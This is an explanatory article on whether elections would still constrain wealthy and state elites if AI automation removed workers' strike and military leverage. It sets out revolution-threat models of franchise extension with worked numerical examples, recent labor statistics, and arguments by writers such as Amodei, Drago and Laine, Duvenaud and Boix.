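# Elections as a check on elites when workers have no leverage

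## What elections do and what may stand behind them

In an election, voters choose who will hold public office until the next election. Under universal suffrage, nearly every adult citizen has one vote, and each vote counts the same regardless of what the voter owns. Most of the older democracies adopted this system between the late nineteenth and late twentieth centuries. For much of that period, the people gaining the vote were also hard to do without, because they staffed the factories and railways, paid the taxes and filled the armies.

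Scholars have long argued over how far the power of elections depends on elites' need for ordinary people. Some writers on artificial intelligence now argue that votes count only while elites need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that machines able to fill these roles would therefore make elections powerless. Others hold that elections also constrain elites for reasons that do not depend on this need.

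In this dispute, elites are the small group that holds most of a country's wealth or controls its state. These are often different people, and they don't have the same power over elections. A general with no fortune can cancel one, but a billionaire with no office would need the help of people who hold office.

### How an election constrains elites

Elections check elites most directly by letting voters remove a president or a parliamentary majority without violence and without proving that the incumbents broke any law. This works only on the elites who control the state, since voters do not elect the owners of banks and mines.

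Voters' power to remove a government has much of its effect before they use it. A minister who will face the voters in eighteen months has a reason to drop a plan that would anger them, so elections can constrain a government that never loses one. The effect is hard to measure, because a policy that nobody dared to propose leaves little trace. It also depends on the minister believing that officials will count the votes honestly and that losers will leave office. Rulers who expect to stay whatever the count no longer have this reason to avoid angering voters, even if elections are still held on schedule.

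Elections reach the wealthy through legislation. Imagine five voters with incomes of $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $350,000. A flat tax of 10% raises $50,000, and an equal division of the proceeds gives each voter $10,000. The voter in the middle pays $4,000 and comes out $6,000 ahead. Four of the five gain, and the richest loses $25,000. Whenever income is this lopsided, a majority has both a motive to tax the top and, under universal suffrage, the legal means. The same majority can set safety rules, break up a monopoly or cap a rent. (Whether real majorities do much of this is another matter.)

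A tax law doesn't collect money by itself. An assessor has to send the bill, a bank has to disclose the account, a judge has to rule against the taxpayer who won't pay, and the police have to enforce the ruling. At each step somebody could refuse, take a bribe, or obey someone else.

### Legal power and actual power

Legal (de jure) power is power that rules and offices confer, such as a vote, a veto or a right of way. Actual (de facto) power comes from wealth, weapons, numbers or organization, regardless of the rules. For example, a truck driver has the actual power to keep going at a marked crossing even though a pedestrian has the legal power to make the truck stop.

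Nearly all drivers stop, of course. They fear a fine, or the anger of bystanders, or they have always stopped and would be ashamed not to. The pedestrian's right is real because something stands behind it, and it can be hard to tell from the curb which of these things is doing the work. The voter is in a similar position. Call whatever makes it costly for elites to ignore or cancel an election result its backing. There are six main candidates:

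- People who can't remove a ruler by ballot may try to do it by revolt, and a ruler who fears this has a reason to leave the ballot alone.
- A state that needs millions of willing soldiers has to offer them something, and the vote is one of the things it can offer.
- Workers can strike, stopping production and transport until elites honor the result.
- A public result under known rules lets millions of people coordinate, so that a ruler who defies it faces all of them at once and not one at a time.
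- Courts can declare a decree unlawful, which puts the careers and the liberty of the officials who carry it out at risk.
- After enough elections, habit and belief may be sufficient: officers, clerks and defeated candidates comply because they think it right, or because nothing else occurs to them.

Elections can have more than one of these supports at once, and the supports may reinforce each other, as when a crowd gathers because of a court's ruling. The two camps disagree about how much would remain if the economic and military supports disappeared.

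### How a strike exerts force

Labor leverage is the power people have because they can hurt elites by refusing to work. If the crews of a freight railway strike, goods stop moving, and mills that run short of coal produce less. The railway and the mills lose revenue but still owe interest and rent, and the treasury collects less tax. Passengers are stranded, shops are empty, and crowds gather at the depots, causing disorder in more places than the police can cover.

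The strikers also lose wages, so a strike succeeds if, before they run out of savings or solidarity, the other side's losses exceed what it would lose by giving in.

A political strike is a stoppage aimed at the government or the constitution, not at an employer's terms. Strikers might demand a wider franchise (the legal right to vote, and the set of people who hold it) or the return of a cabinet that soldiers have thrown out. Employers can't grant these demands, so the strike has to put pressure on the government. It does so partly by reducing government revenue and paralyzing transport, and partly through owners who would rather see the government settle than go on losing money.

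Automation weakens the leverage of a strike because machines keep working through it. If a port earns $1 million a day and dockworkers do all the work, a walkout costs the owner the full $1 million a day. If automated cranes and trucks can handle 90% of the traffic alone, the same walkout costs $100,000 a day. The owner can then hold out ten times as long for the same loss, while the strikers' savings last no longer than before.

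Workers' leverage need not decline smoothly, though. Partial automation can concentrate it in fewer hands before it disappears under full automation, when machines do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people. If the cranes run themselves but need a dozen technicians to maintain them, those twelve can stop all the work the cranes do. This does little for the electorate at large, because the twelve may well prefer to use their leverage to raise their own pay.

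People without work can still cause disorder by filling a square or blocking a road. Their power then comes from their numbers and depends heavily on what the police and the army are prepared to do.

### Labor in late 2026

Full automation has not happened. American employers had about 147 million wage and salary workers in 2025. In November 2026, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr saw "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). But he also pointed to signs that AI was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones.

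Labor's share of US income has nonetheless fallen to a record low by two measures. Wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total of all earnings from economic activity, in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that this puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Another series, which Reuters cited, stood at 52.8% in the second quarter, after staying between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century.

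A smaller share need not mean smaller paychecks. The average hourly wage equals labor's share multiplied by output per hour worked:

wage = labor share × (output ÷ hours)

If workers' share of output drops from 60% to 50% while output per hour rises from $100 to $130, the hourly wage still increases from $60 to $65. Autor and Kausik (2026) estimated in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the falling share contributed about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that cut the share also raised output. Their model assumes competitive markets. If the share fell because dominant firms were taking more profit, they would expect wages to fall too.

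AI is also not clearly the cause of the decline in workers' share of income. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the share was at a record low before the AI boom had properly begun, and cites the economist Gregory Daco's view that the recent productivity gains predate AI. Economists disagree about how much of the long decline to attribute to weaker bargaining power, automation and the way statisticians record business income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). Housing explains part of the decline. National accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would earn by letting out their own homes, and rental income grew 92% between early 2015 and early 2026 while wages and salaries grew 68%, according to *The false panic over workers' declining share of income*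 from ITIF, a Washington technology-policy think tank.

The labor share is at best a rough guide to workers' leverage, because it measures what employers pay for work, while a strike's force depends on what they lose without it. The twelve technicians at the port might earn a tiny part of its revenue and still be able to close it. The labor share does show that employers still need workers. Half of an economy of roughly $33 trillion is more than $16 trillion a year, and employers would not pay that for work they could do without. Autor and Kausik worry more about the politics than about the pay. They expect dangers for the stability of democratic governments if workers own little of the capital that earns the rest of the income.

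Workers also need organization to use their leverage, and organization has been declining for longer and more steeply. The legal scholars Alan Bogg and Cynthia Estlund, in Verfassungsblog's *Democracy and Work* (2025), describe an implicit bargain in twentieth-century North America and Europe in which workers accepted a measure of subordination on the job and less industrial conflict in return for economic security, a fairer distribution of power and civic respect. Independent unions with the right to strike held employers to this bargain, but in Bogg and Estlund's account those structures began to weaken in the 1970s. Union membership in the United States fell from 20.1% of wage and salary workers (17.7 million people) in 1983 to 10.0% (14.7 million) in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). The 2025 rate was 32.9% in the public sector and 5.9% in the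 private sector. Within the private sector, it was 0.8% in finance but 17.8% in utilities and 13.6% in transportation and warehousing, which matters for leverage because stoppages in those two industries quickly affect everyone else.

Strike activity has fallen far more than union membership. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026) lists 30 stoppages of at least 1,000 workers. They involved 306,800 people and led to the loss of about 1.5 million working days, 784,400 of them in private industry. An official historical table, *Work Stoppages Involving 1,000 or More Workers, 1947-2003*, gives 48.8 million days for 1952 and 60.9 million for 1959, the year of a long national steel strike. The 1959 total was 0.43% of all working time. By a rough calculation, the 2025 total was about 0.004%, a hundredth of the 1959 share.

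These counts include lockouts, though the Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025* notes that lockouts are rare enough for the series to stand in for strikes. The counts also vary widely from year to year, rising from 25,300 workers in 2017 to 485,200 in 2018. They leave out workers at other firms who are idled because a stoppage cuts off parts or services, which is where a well-placed strike does its damage. Even in 1959, more than 99% of working time was unaffected, so the total of lost days was never a good measure of a strike's force, though it is better evidence of how often workers were willing and able to strike.

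The people who strike have also changed. Manufacturing supplied 6,200 of the workers in the 2025 stoppages, about 2%. State and local government had 17 stoppages that year and private industry had 13, compared with 10 and 21 the year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *More work stoppages in state and local government than private industry* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *In a cooling strike climate, healthcare heated up* summarized a separate, broader tracker, which recorded about 1.2 million strike days in health care and social assistance, nearly double the figure for manufacturing, in a year when stoppages overall fell by almost 16%. American strikers are now largely teachers, nurses and other public service workers. Their strikes hurt patients and parents within hours but take longer to affect the owners of capital.

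### Three questions to keep apart

The question of whether democracy could outlast workers' leverage can mean three things. Would citizens keep the vote and elections continue? Would election results still remove rulers, and would laws passed by a majority actually take money from the rich? Could people regain the vote after losing it?

Elections can survive in a country yet do little to constrain its elites, for example when they run on time for decades but an unelected council decides who can stand. The forces that may protect elections are also useful at different times. A court can defend a franchise that already exists, but it is unlikely to restore one after a ruler has replaced the judges. Strikes, by contrast, might matter little in an ordinary election year but be decisive in the week after a coup.

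If workers won the vote by striking, that bears most directly on whether people without leverage could win it back after losing it. It doesn't show that an established vote would disappear once strikes lost their force, because the pressure that created an institution may not be what maintains it. Similarly, a long run of peaceful elections among people who never strike is some evidence about whether elections would survive, but hardly any about whether people could regain them. A country that lost its elections while employers still needed workers could try to regain them through strikes, but after full automation it would need another way.

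## The argument that votes need economic or military backing

Some writers on AI think votes count only while elites need ordinary people, but they differ on what will happen once that need disappears. Some of them expect rulers to abolish elections. Others expect elections to continue while a few very rich people decide policy, or expect governments to stop spending on a public they no longer need.

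### How its proponents put it

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the idea that the economy needs the whole population. If ordinary people lose that leverage, he argues, democracy's implicit social contract may stop working. He worries here that a small group could become so rich that it effectively controls government policy, and he treats the use of force against citizens as a separate danger. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP in the Gilded Age. The same share was about $600 billion when Amodei wrote, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Amodei thinks AI could produce personal fortunes well into the trillions.

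Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies, which they call "powerful actors", look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten these actors' hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes gains from schools, roads and fair courts because these raise the incomes it taxes. Drago and Laine expect a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to lose this motive, much as many rentier states (states that live mainly on oil or other resource income) neglect their citizens. They argue that the curse is taking hold when other countries' revenues start to look like those of Norway, where oil supplies about 30% of government revenue, or Saudi Arabia, where it supplies about 75%. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of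 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

Losing the tax motive would not by itself make voters powerless, because Drago and Laine list voting as a separate source of power. A majority could order the government to keep the schools open even if the schools no longer paid for themselves. Drago and Laine address this possibility by claiming that citizens can remove their leaders because leaders "cannot have an economy or a military without the people". Their argument about elections depends mostly on this claim, which implies that people who lose their economic value also lose the force of their vote. If the claim is wrong, people could still use their votes to make elites pay for things that no longer profit elites.

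In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who coauthored the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that states which educated their citizens and gave them political power built more productive economies and better armies. This helped them compete with other states, whatever their rulers believed. After automation, he expects the same competition to favor states that restrict civil liberties. Drago and Laine give an ancient example of technology affecting the distribution of power. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron made it possible to arm whole infantries, and power became less concentrated.

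Duvenaud also points out that legal power has not always protected the people who held it. Kings once had absolute power and became figureheads, and the English aristocracy owned the land but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He is writing about people who might nominally own a machine economy, but the same could happen to voters. Institutions can also long outlast their original function. Britain still has a monarch, though its governments could have managed without one for generations, and elections could similarly continue after they stopped constraining anyone.

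Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, reduces the theory of power behind the argument to a formula:

power ⇔ (violence or work) and coordination

A group has a say in the political order if, and only if, it can act together and can either fight or withhold vital work. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too poor and scattered to use their leverage. Soviet citizens were literate and vital to the economy, but in Borretti's view surveillance and censorship kept them from organizing. Borretti expects advanced AI to remove all of these conditions at once, since machines would do the vital work, drones would defeat any uprising, and cheap surveillance would prevent people from organizing one. People might find new work as therapists, personal chefs or fitness instructors, but going on strike wouldn't give them leverage because elites can live without those services.

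This formula leaves out votes, so it assumes the disputed claim that voting has no power beyond that of the strike or uprising backing it.

The power to strike might pass from workers to the owners of AI systems. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) explores what he calls a tail risk, that a few companies come to control much of the world's cognitive work. These companies could then disrupt a country as a national strike does, by denying it access to critical software. Carvalho expects that elites in this scenario would have reason to undo twentieth-century reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income for people displaced by AI.

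Elites able to defy voters would still need a motive to turn against elections. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and last, offers one. If automation makes societies more unequal, voters will demand more redistribution, so the rich will lose more from elections just as they stop gaining anything from a loyal and educated public. Von Knebel quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote *Homo Deus*, as saying that the success of democracies in the twentieth century "depended on unique technological conditions that may prove ephemeral". Several of these writers also note that mass democracy is recent. Its short history is a reason not to assume it will last, but two centuries of evidence from a fast-changing world can't show much about whether it will end.

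### The argument step by step

These versions differ in emphasis, but they share four premises:

1. Elites accepted universal suffrage because they depended on ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. The same dependence keeps elites from canceling or ignoring elections today.
3. Full automation would end that dependence.
4. Nothing else would then make it too costly for elites to cancel or ignore elections.

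If so, elites could cancel or ignore elections after full automation whenever they expected to gain by it.

This conclusion follows from the claims about automation and the lack of a substitute, so it doesn't strictly need the history of how people won the vote. But the history makes those claims more believable. If elites gave people the vote only because they needed them, it seems natural that elites respect the vote only because they still need them.

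But the conditions that win a right need not be the ones that maintain it. Suppose a tenant signs a ten-year lease in a slump, when the landlord is desperate. The tenant still pays the low rent after the market recovers, because a court will enforce the lease. Conversely, reformers might grant a right out of conviction, and the right might later survive only because workers would strike to defend it.

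In some formal theories, the vote is valuable because it outlasts the pressure that won it. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models how capitalist societies survive unrest when the poor can threaten revolt only for a while. Elites could promise them higher benefits, but nobody would believe the promise once the danger had passed. So elites make their concessions credible by building them into institutions such as the franchise and constitutional social rights, an idea that comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Such a theory still has to explain why elites can't take the vote back later, since a ruler, unlike the landlord in the example, may be able to dismiss the judge.

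Von Knebel gives different explanations for why elites extended the vote and why democracies lasted. Elites extended the vote partly because of growing equality, the need for willing soldiers and the value of educated workers. Democracies lasted because they grew faster, fought better and handled information better than dictatorships. Only some of these advantages depend on elites' need for labor. A government that hears about its mistakes from newspapers and opposition parties has an advantage even if nobody in the country works. Von Knebel expects AI to erode this advantage too, by letting autocrats process the masses of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. An autocrat whose officials are afraid to report bad news would still have a problem, though, because faster processing doesn't correct false reports.

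Different evidence bears on each premise:

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence won the vote | Elites extended the franchise soonest where strikes, taxes or conscription gave people most leverage | Groups with little leverage won the vote just as easily |
| Dependence maintains the vote | Groups lost the vote, or its effects, when elites stopped needing their work | Such groups kept the vote and still got results from it |
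| Automation would end dependence | Production, tax revenue and armed force come to need very few people | Machines can't replace a vital core of workers, soldiers or officials |
| Nothing would replace dependence | Where labor leverage is already weak, elites defy election results and pay no price | Courts, officers, crowds or rival elites enforce results there |

The evidence on how people won the vote is mixed. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main force, partly because countries where citizens own many guns are not noticeably more democratic. Gun ownership is a weak test, since a crowd can paralyze a capital without guns. Von Knebel also doubts that the value of educated workers explains the spread of the vote. Schooling took decades to yield returns and spread its benefits across the whole economy, so a factory owner had little reason to give up political power for it.

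It is harder to test whether dependence maintains the vote. If it did, we might expect countries to become more authoritarian as people left farms and factories for service jobs, since most service workers can't stop production. Borretti admits that the opposite happened, and replies that office workers free-ride on truck drivers and dockworkers. About 80% of the French economy is services, but strikers in the rest can still paralyze the country. This could be true, but as Borretti concedes, it makes the theory hard to falsify, because democracies could look perfectly stable until machines replaced the last vital worker. A lack of unrest is also weak evidence either way. In *Crisis without Collapse*, uprisings never occur, because elites make concessions in time, so the threat of an uprising may be working even in a quiet country.

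Governments still depend heavily on workers for revenue. Taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of government revenue in the United States and 46% in Britain in 2024, according to the journalist Chris Dorrell in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*. Governments could replace this revenue by taxing capital more heavily, but they would then have one less reason to care whether their citizens can earn a living.

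### Boix's case that elections can repair the damage

The political scientist Carles Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, thinks a full democratic crisis in the rich democracies is unlikely. In his theory, a group accepts elections when it does at least as well under them as it would by supporting a dictatorship, after paying the costs of setting one up:

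value of elections ≥ value of dictatorship − cost of imposing it

Suppose a group of owners expects to pay $30 million a year in taxes under elected governments and $10 million under a friendly dictator. If its share of the costs of a coup and the repression that follows is $25 million a year, the group accepts elections, because the dictatorship would save it only $20 million. Strikes can add to the cost of a dictatorship, but so can crowds, mutinous soldiers or hostile neighbors. If automation cut the group's costs to $15 million a year, the owners would prefer the dictator, unless the tax savings also fell below that amount.

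Labor leverage is therefore only one of the things that can sustain elections, and Boix expects AI to strengthen others. He expects it to raise average incomes in rich countries, and richer people lose less well-being from each extra dollar of tax. He cites research covering all sovereign countries since 1900, which found that high levels of development canceled inequality's damage to democratic stability, and he notes that established democracies have not broken down in wealthy countries. He also expects AI to make wealth more mobile, and owners who can move digital know-how abroad have less to fear from an elected government at home.

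Boix argues that elections can "re-equilibrate" a democracy after an economic shock. If people lose their jobs to automation, they threaten to vote out the government. Politicians who want to stay in office respond with retraining, public spending or even rules that block some technologies. If the measures work, tensions ease and fewer people have reason to turn against democracy. Nobody has to strike, because the threat of losing the next election is enough to make politicians act. Boix thinks dictatorships are very unlikely to correct themselves in this way.

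Boix adds the condition that the shock must not be too abrupt or too large. He considers it most likely that AI will replace all but very highly skilled workers, and treats full automation as a more radical scenario. Under full automation, he expects all workers to lose and, if machines remain expensive to own, inequality to become extreme. He also recognizes that elites' incentives would change. In the twentieth century, businesses gained from public health care and schools because they needed healthy, trained workers. AI companies that employ few people may resist paying for such programs, and voters with no prospect of a good job may demand money instead. Boix accepts much of what Drago and Laine say about incentives, but he thinks voters can overcome the companies' resistance.

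His point about mobile wealth is only partly reassuring. Owners who can move their assets out of a government's reach have little reason to overthrow it, but voters then have little chance of taxing them to reduce inequality. Elections would survive partly because they no longer threatened the rich. Von Knebel suggests that AI wealth may be less mobile, more like oil, in which case elites would have more to fear from voters and more reason to attack elections. Both views could be partly right, since a company can copy a model to another country much more easily than it can move a data center.

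Boix himself acknowledges that elections can repair a democracy only if politicians answer to the public, and that the owners of AI could use campaign donations, lobbying and personal connections to prevent that. The richest 0.01% of American households gave between 10% and 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. They gave about as much as trade unions did in the 1980s and early 1990s, but four times as much by 2012. These figures measure donations, not control over policy. Still, a legislature captured by owners would not make the corrections that Boix relies on. Amodei describes a similar danger to elections, though Boix is more hopeful.

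### Whether voters could act in time

Even if elections would eventually lose their force without labor leverage, that could take a long time. Drago and Laine concede that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, and argue only that incentives shape societies in the long run. Borretti calls a democracy that survives by inertia fragile, but ranks inertia as the most likely reason democracy might survive powerful AI. The people with the jobs and the guns may prefer the existing system to chaos until the dangerous period has passed.

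*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper that Duvenaud coauthored, accepts that states would lose an incentive to serve their citizens, and that power could concentrate among capital owners, executives and officials. But it argues that a gradual loss of influence would give voters time to see the problem and understand it better as it developed, whereas a coup may leave no time to respond. Voters could also use AI to help them respond, for example by giving every citizen a system that represents their political interests. This would work only if the systems served the citizens using them.

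Voters who act early would also still have labor leverage. Dorrell describes how American dockworkers struck in 2024 and won protection against fully automated machines, though not a total ban on automating port equipment. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scripts after striking for nearly five months in 2023. Amodei urges billionaires to support a well-designed tax on AI wealth, because otherwise they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He assumes that the public still has enough power of this kind to tax the rich against their will.

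Duvenaud replies that voters may see the problem and still be unable to get what they vote for. Politicians will promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, but a government that slowed automation would fall behind its rivals, so every party would end up abandoning the promise. Drago and Laine similarly argue that if a country taxed AI companies to fund a basic income, countries without the tax could pull ahead.

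How much this matters depends on how fierce the competition is and how much it costs to support people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that only a few states and companies lead in AI, which should make agreements between them easier. A much richer country could also afford to be more generous. If output grew tenfold, paying everyone today's average income would take a tenth of it. Duvenaud concedes that people might live in comfort for a long time before they had to compete with machines for land or energy, and says he has no "slam-dunk" account of how they would end up with nothing.

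Duvenaud is more worried about protest. Today most people have jobs and can't block roads all day. If 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, he thinks, governments would have to restrict protest or collapse. Wiblin pointed out that citizens who could bring down a state still have power. Duvenaud agreed that governments would crack down because the protests would be so effective. So even in his scenario people have some leverage after they stop working, at least while a ruler has to persuade human police to suppress them. Boix raises the possibility of a fully robotic force, which would not need persuading. He also suggests that people who could no longer organize street protests might attack AI systems instead.

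Redistribution could create a new weakness, because groups living on a fixed pool of state payments would each have a reason to argue that others deserve less. Duvenaud compares people in this position to baby birds, each of which gets less food when another gets more. The government would have to decide whose way of life to support, and it could use that power to reward its supporters. The danger is smaller if the law pays every adult the same amount, because officials then have fewer decisions to make.

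Delay is also risky. Von Knebel cites research finding that economic development makes a slide toward autocracy less likely to begin but gives no protection once it has begun. Only about a fifth of the democracies that started to slide avoided breakdown. If a slide caused by AI followed this pattern, wealth and inertia might hold a democracy steady for years but help little once voters noticed that something was wrong. In Dorrell's article, AI policy researcher Miranda Bogen raised the question of whether governments would respond to public pressure or to other interests.

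Some proposals would try to replace workers' leverage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports sharing the benefits of automation in a way that would give people leverage "akin to how laborers currently have the power to withhold their work". Boix suggests giving everyone a sum of capital at birth, perhaps funded by a tax on robots, and letting them spend only the returns. He would introduce this once AI had created a permanently unemployed class. Carvalho's argument implies that this could be too late, because elites who no longer needed the unemployed would have no reason to agree.

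Such rights would also need backing, because shares are only useful if courts and officials recognize who owns them, and a ruler who can cancel an election may be able to cancel shares too. Workers can withhold their labor without a court's help. Early action would therefore protect voters better if it gave them something they could withhold without the state's help, or if it kept rulers dependent on large numbers of people who could refuse orders.

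## The threat of revolution and the spread of the vote

Before the Reform Act of 1832, fewer than one in ten British adults could vote, and policy suited the rich and aristocratic people who could. They then shared their power by extending the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. This cost them money, as taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% by 1927 and weighed more heavily on the rich. Most other Western countries also extended the vote in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and redistribution usually increased afterwards.

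The most influential explanation is that elites feared revolution. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argued that this was the main reason elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer people the vote. If they are right, poorer people needed some other form of power to win the vote, though it did not necessarily come from their labor.

### Why a promise was not enough

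In this theory, a rich elite controls the state. Everyone else is poorer, far more numerous and usually unable to act together. Occasionally a lost war, a failed harvest or a slump lets them do so, and for a while they could bring down the government. Elites would then like to keep the peace by promising benefits paid for by taxes on themselves.

But, as in the *Crisis without Collapse* model, the poor won't trust elites to keep paying once the danger has passed, so they may prefer to revolt while they can. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson call this a commitment problem. The vote solves it by changing who will set taxes in later years, when there is no threat of revolt.

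They find the same logic in the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Parliament deposed James II with the help of a Dutch army, but it could not count on that help in every later dispute with a king. So it used its temporary advantage to secure regular sessions and control of public finance, which kept later kings from returning to the old ways.

The poor want the vote mainly for what it will bring them. In *Our Argument*, the second chapter of the 2006 book, Acemoglu and Robinson quote J. R. Stephens, a leader of the Chartists, the British movement for working men's suffrage, who called the vote "a knife and fork question" in 1839. (They think their theory explains the vote for men better than the vote for women.)

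According to the theory, if the poor could threaten revolt every year, elites would have to provide benefits every year, and the poor could believe a promise of benefits without having the vote. A labor movement that is always strong should therefore win benefits, while one that is strong only occasionally should win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson see this pattern in the late nineteenth century. Germany had Europe's largest socialist party and its best-organized workers, and its rulers created a welfare state but kept parliament weak. Britain and France, where unions and socialist parties had little influence, extended the franchise. Germany became a full democracy only in 1919, after its armies had collapsed.

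In this theory, people demand the vote when they expect to lose their leverage soon, which doesn't fit well with the claim that steady dependence on workers won the vote.

### The model in numbers

The simplest version in the 2006 book has few parts. The rich are a share δ of the population and receive a share θ of all income. A revolt always succeeds but destroys a share μ of income, and the poor divide the rest among themselves. If average income is ȳ, a poor person has (1 − θ)ȳ/(1 − δ) under the existing order and (1 − μ)ȳ/(1 − δ) after a revolt. Revolt therefore pays when

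θ > μ

This is the revolution constraint. The poor gain from a revolt if it destroys a smaller share of income than the rich now receive.

Imagine 100 people with a total income of $9 million. Ten of them are rich and receive half of it (θ = 0.5), or $450,000 each, while the other ninety receive $50,000 each. A revolt that destroyed 40% of all income (μ = 0.4) would leave $5.4 million, or $60,000 for each of the ninety. Because θ is greater than μ, the ninety would be better off revolting.

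Now suppose that the ninety would use the vote to introduce a 30% flat tax and share the proceeds equally among all 100 people. Each poor person would pay $15,000, receive $27,000 and end up with $62,000, slightly more than after a revolt. The rich could offer the same tax without giving the poor the vote, but they might later cancel it. A poor person would gain $12,000 from the tax if the rich kept their word, and $10,000 from a revolt. So the offer would prevent a revolt only if the poor thought there was at least a five-in-six chance that the rich would keep the tax.

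Elites can also use force. Repression costs a share κ of income, which in this version includes the incomes of the rich themselves. Democracy would cut a rich person's income from $450,000 to $342,000, a loss of 24%, so the rich prefer repression if it costs them less than that. For any tax rate τ, and ignoring the economic costs of taxation, they prefer repression to democracy when

κ < τ(θ − δ) ÷ θ

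With the numbers above, this is 0.3 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.24. The book's full formula adds a term for the cost of taxation, which makes repression a little more attractive.

Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that democracy should arise at middling levels of inequality. In a fairly equal country the poor have too little to gain from revolt, and this is how they explain the lack of pressure for democracy in Singapore. In a very unequal country democracy would cost the rich so much that they would rather pay for soldiers, as in apartheid South Africa or much of Central America. This prediction has not held up especially well. In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman describe the results of attempts to link inequality to regime type as mixed.

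In the book's fuller version, the game repeats indefinitely and the threat of revolt returns only in some years. Suppose people value next year's income at 90% of this year's. In the example above, benefits alone would satisfy the poor only if the threat returned in more than about 81% of years. Repeating the game also makes repression more tempting, because the rich pay for it only when the threat returns but would pay democratic taxes every year. If the threat returned in half of all years, the rich would accept repression that cost up to about 44% of their income in those years, compared with 24% in the one-year version.

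The 2000 paper set a sharp threshold: elites could rely on benefits if threats were frequent enough, but had to concede the vote if they were rarer. Acemoglu and Robinson published *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* in 2018, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the correction, says it corrected this result, Proposition 1. The original reasoning has a gap. Poor people may settle for benefits in this crisis if they expect to win the vote in the next one, which gives elites a reason to delay. But the poor would have no reason to settle if elites always delayed.

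Closing the gap turns the sharp line into a band where elites concede the vote in some crises and only benefits in others, with no fixed rule. The band can be wide. In the example, leaving repression aside, it runs from threats in about 31% of years to about 81%. The theory still predicts the vote when threats are very rare and benefits when they are very frequent, but its prediction for the cases in between is much less definite.

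### Putting automation into the model

Suppose automation raises the rich's share of income to 90%, and a revolt would now destroy 95% of income, perhaps because owners could disable the machines remotely. The table keeps total income at $9 million for easy comparison. A larger economy would give the same result, because only the shares matter.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
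| Rich people's share of income (θ) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Share of income a revolt destroys (μ) | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Poor person's income now | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Poor person's income after a revolt | $60,000 | $5,000 |
| Poor person's income with the vote and a 30% tax | $62,000 | $34,000 |
| Rich person's income now | $450,000 | $810,000 |
| Rich person's income with the vote and a 30% tax | $342,000 | $594,000 |
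| Cost below which the rich prefer repression to democracy | 24% | about 27% |

After automation, getting the vote would more than triple a poor person's income. But the poor can no longer win it by threatening to revolt, because a revolt would halve their incomes, so the rich don't have to repress them or offer them anything.

Repression matters only if a revolt would still be worthwhile. At a 30% tax, the largest share of their income that the rich would give up for repression rises only from 24% to about 27% as inequality becomes extreme. A fall in the cost of repression could matter much more. If controlling a restless population costs the rich 30% of their income with human soldiers and 5% with machines, they would concede the vote if they had to rely on soldiers and use force if they had machines, at either level of inequality.

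The fixed tax rate understates the effect of inequality, because poorer voters would choose a higher tax. If a revolt still destroyed only 40% of income, the poor could get $60,000 each by revolting, and a 30% tax would no longer satisfy them. Matching what they could seize would take a 62.5% tax. The rich would prefer repression to that tax unless repression cost them more than about 56% of their income.

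It is also unclear whether automation would make revolts more destructive. In their 2000 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson note that some assets, such as people's skills, may be harder to seize than others. Rebels who take over a factory can't make its engineers work well for them, but they might be able to run an automated factory much as its owners did if they had the passwords. Then μ would fall and revolt would become more attractive.

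The assumption that every revolt succeeds is more serious, because automated weapons might affect exactly this. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, use a version of the model in which revolts can fail. The poor don't know whether conditions favor a revolt, and even in favorable conditions it succeeds only with probability p. They revolt if

belief that conditions are favorable > cost of revolt ÷ (p × lifetime gain from success)

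Suppose a successful revolt would be worth $100,000 to each rebel over a lifetime, and the attempt costs each of them $20,000. If p is one half, the poor revolt once they are more than 40% sure that conditions are favorable. If p falls to a quarter, they have to be more than 80% sure. If p is below one fifth, they don't revolt even when they are certain. A ruler with reliable machine soldiers could lower p in this way without making the country any more unequal.

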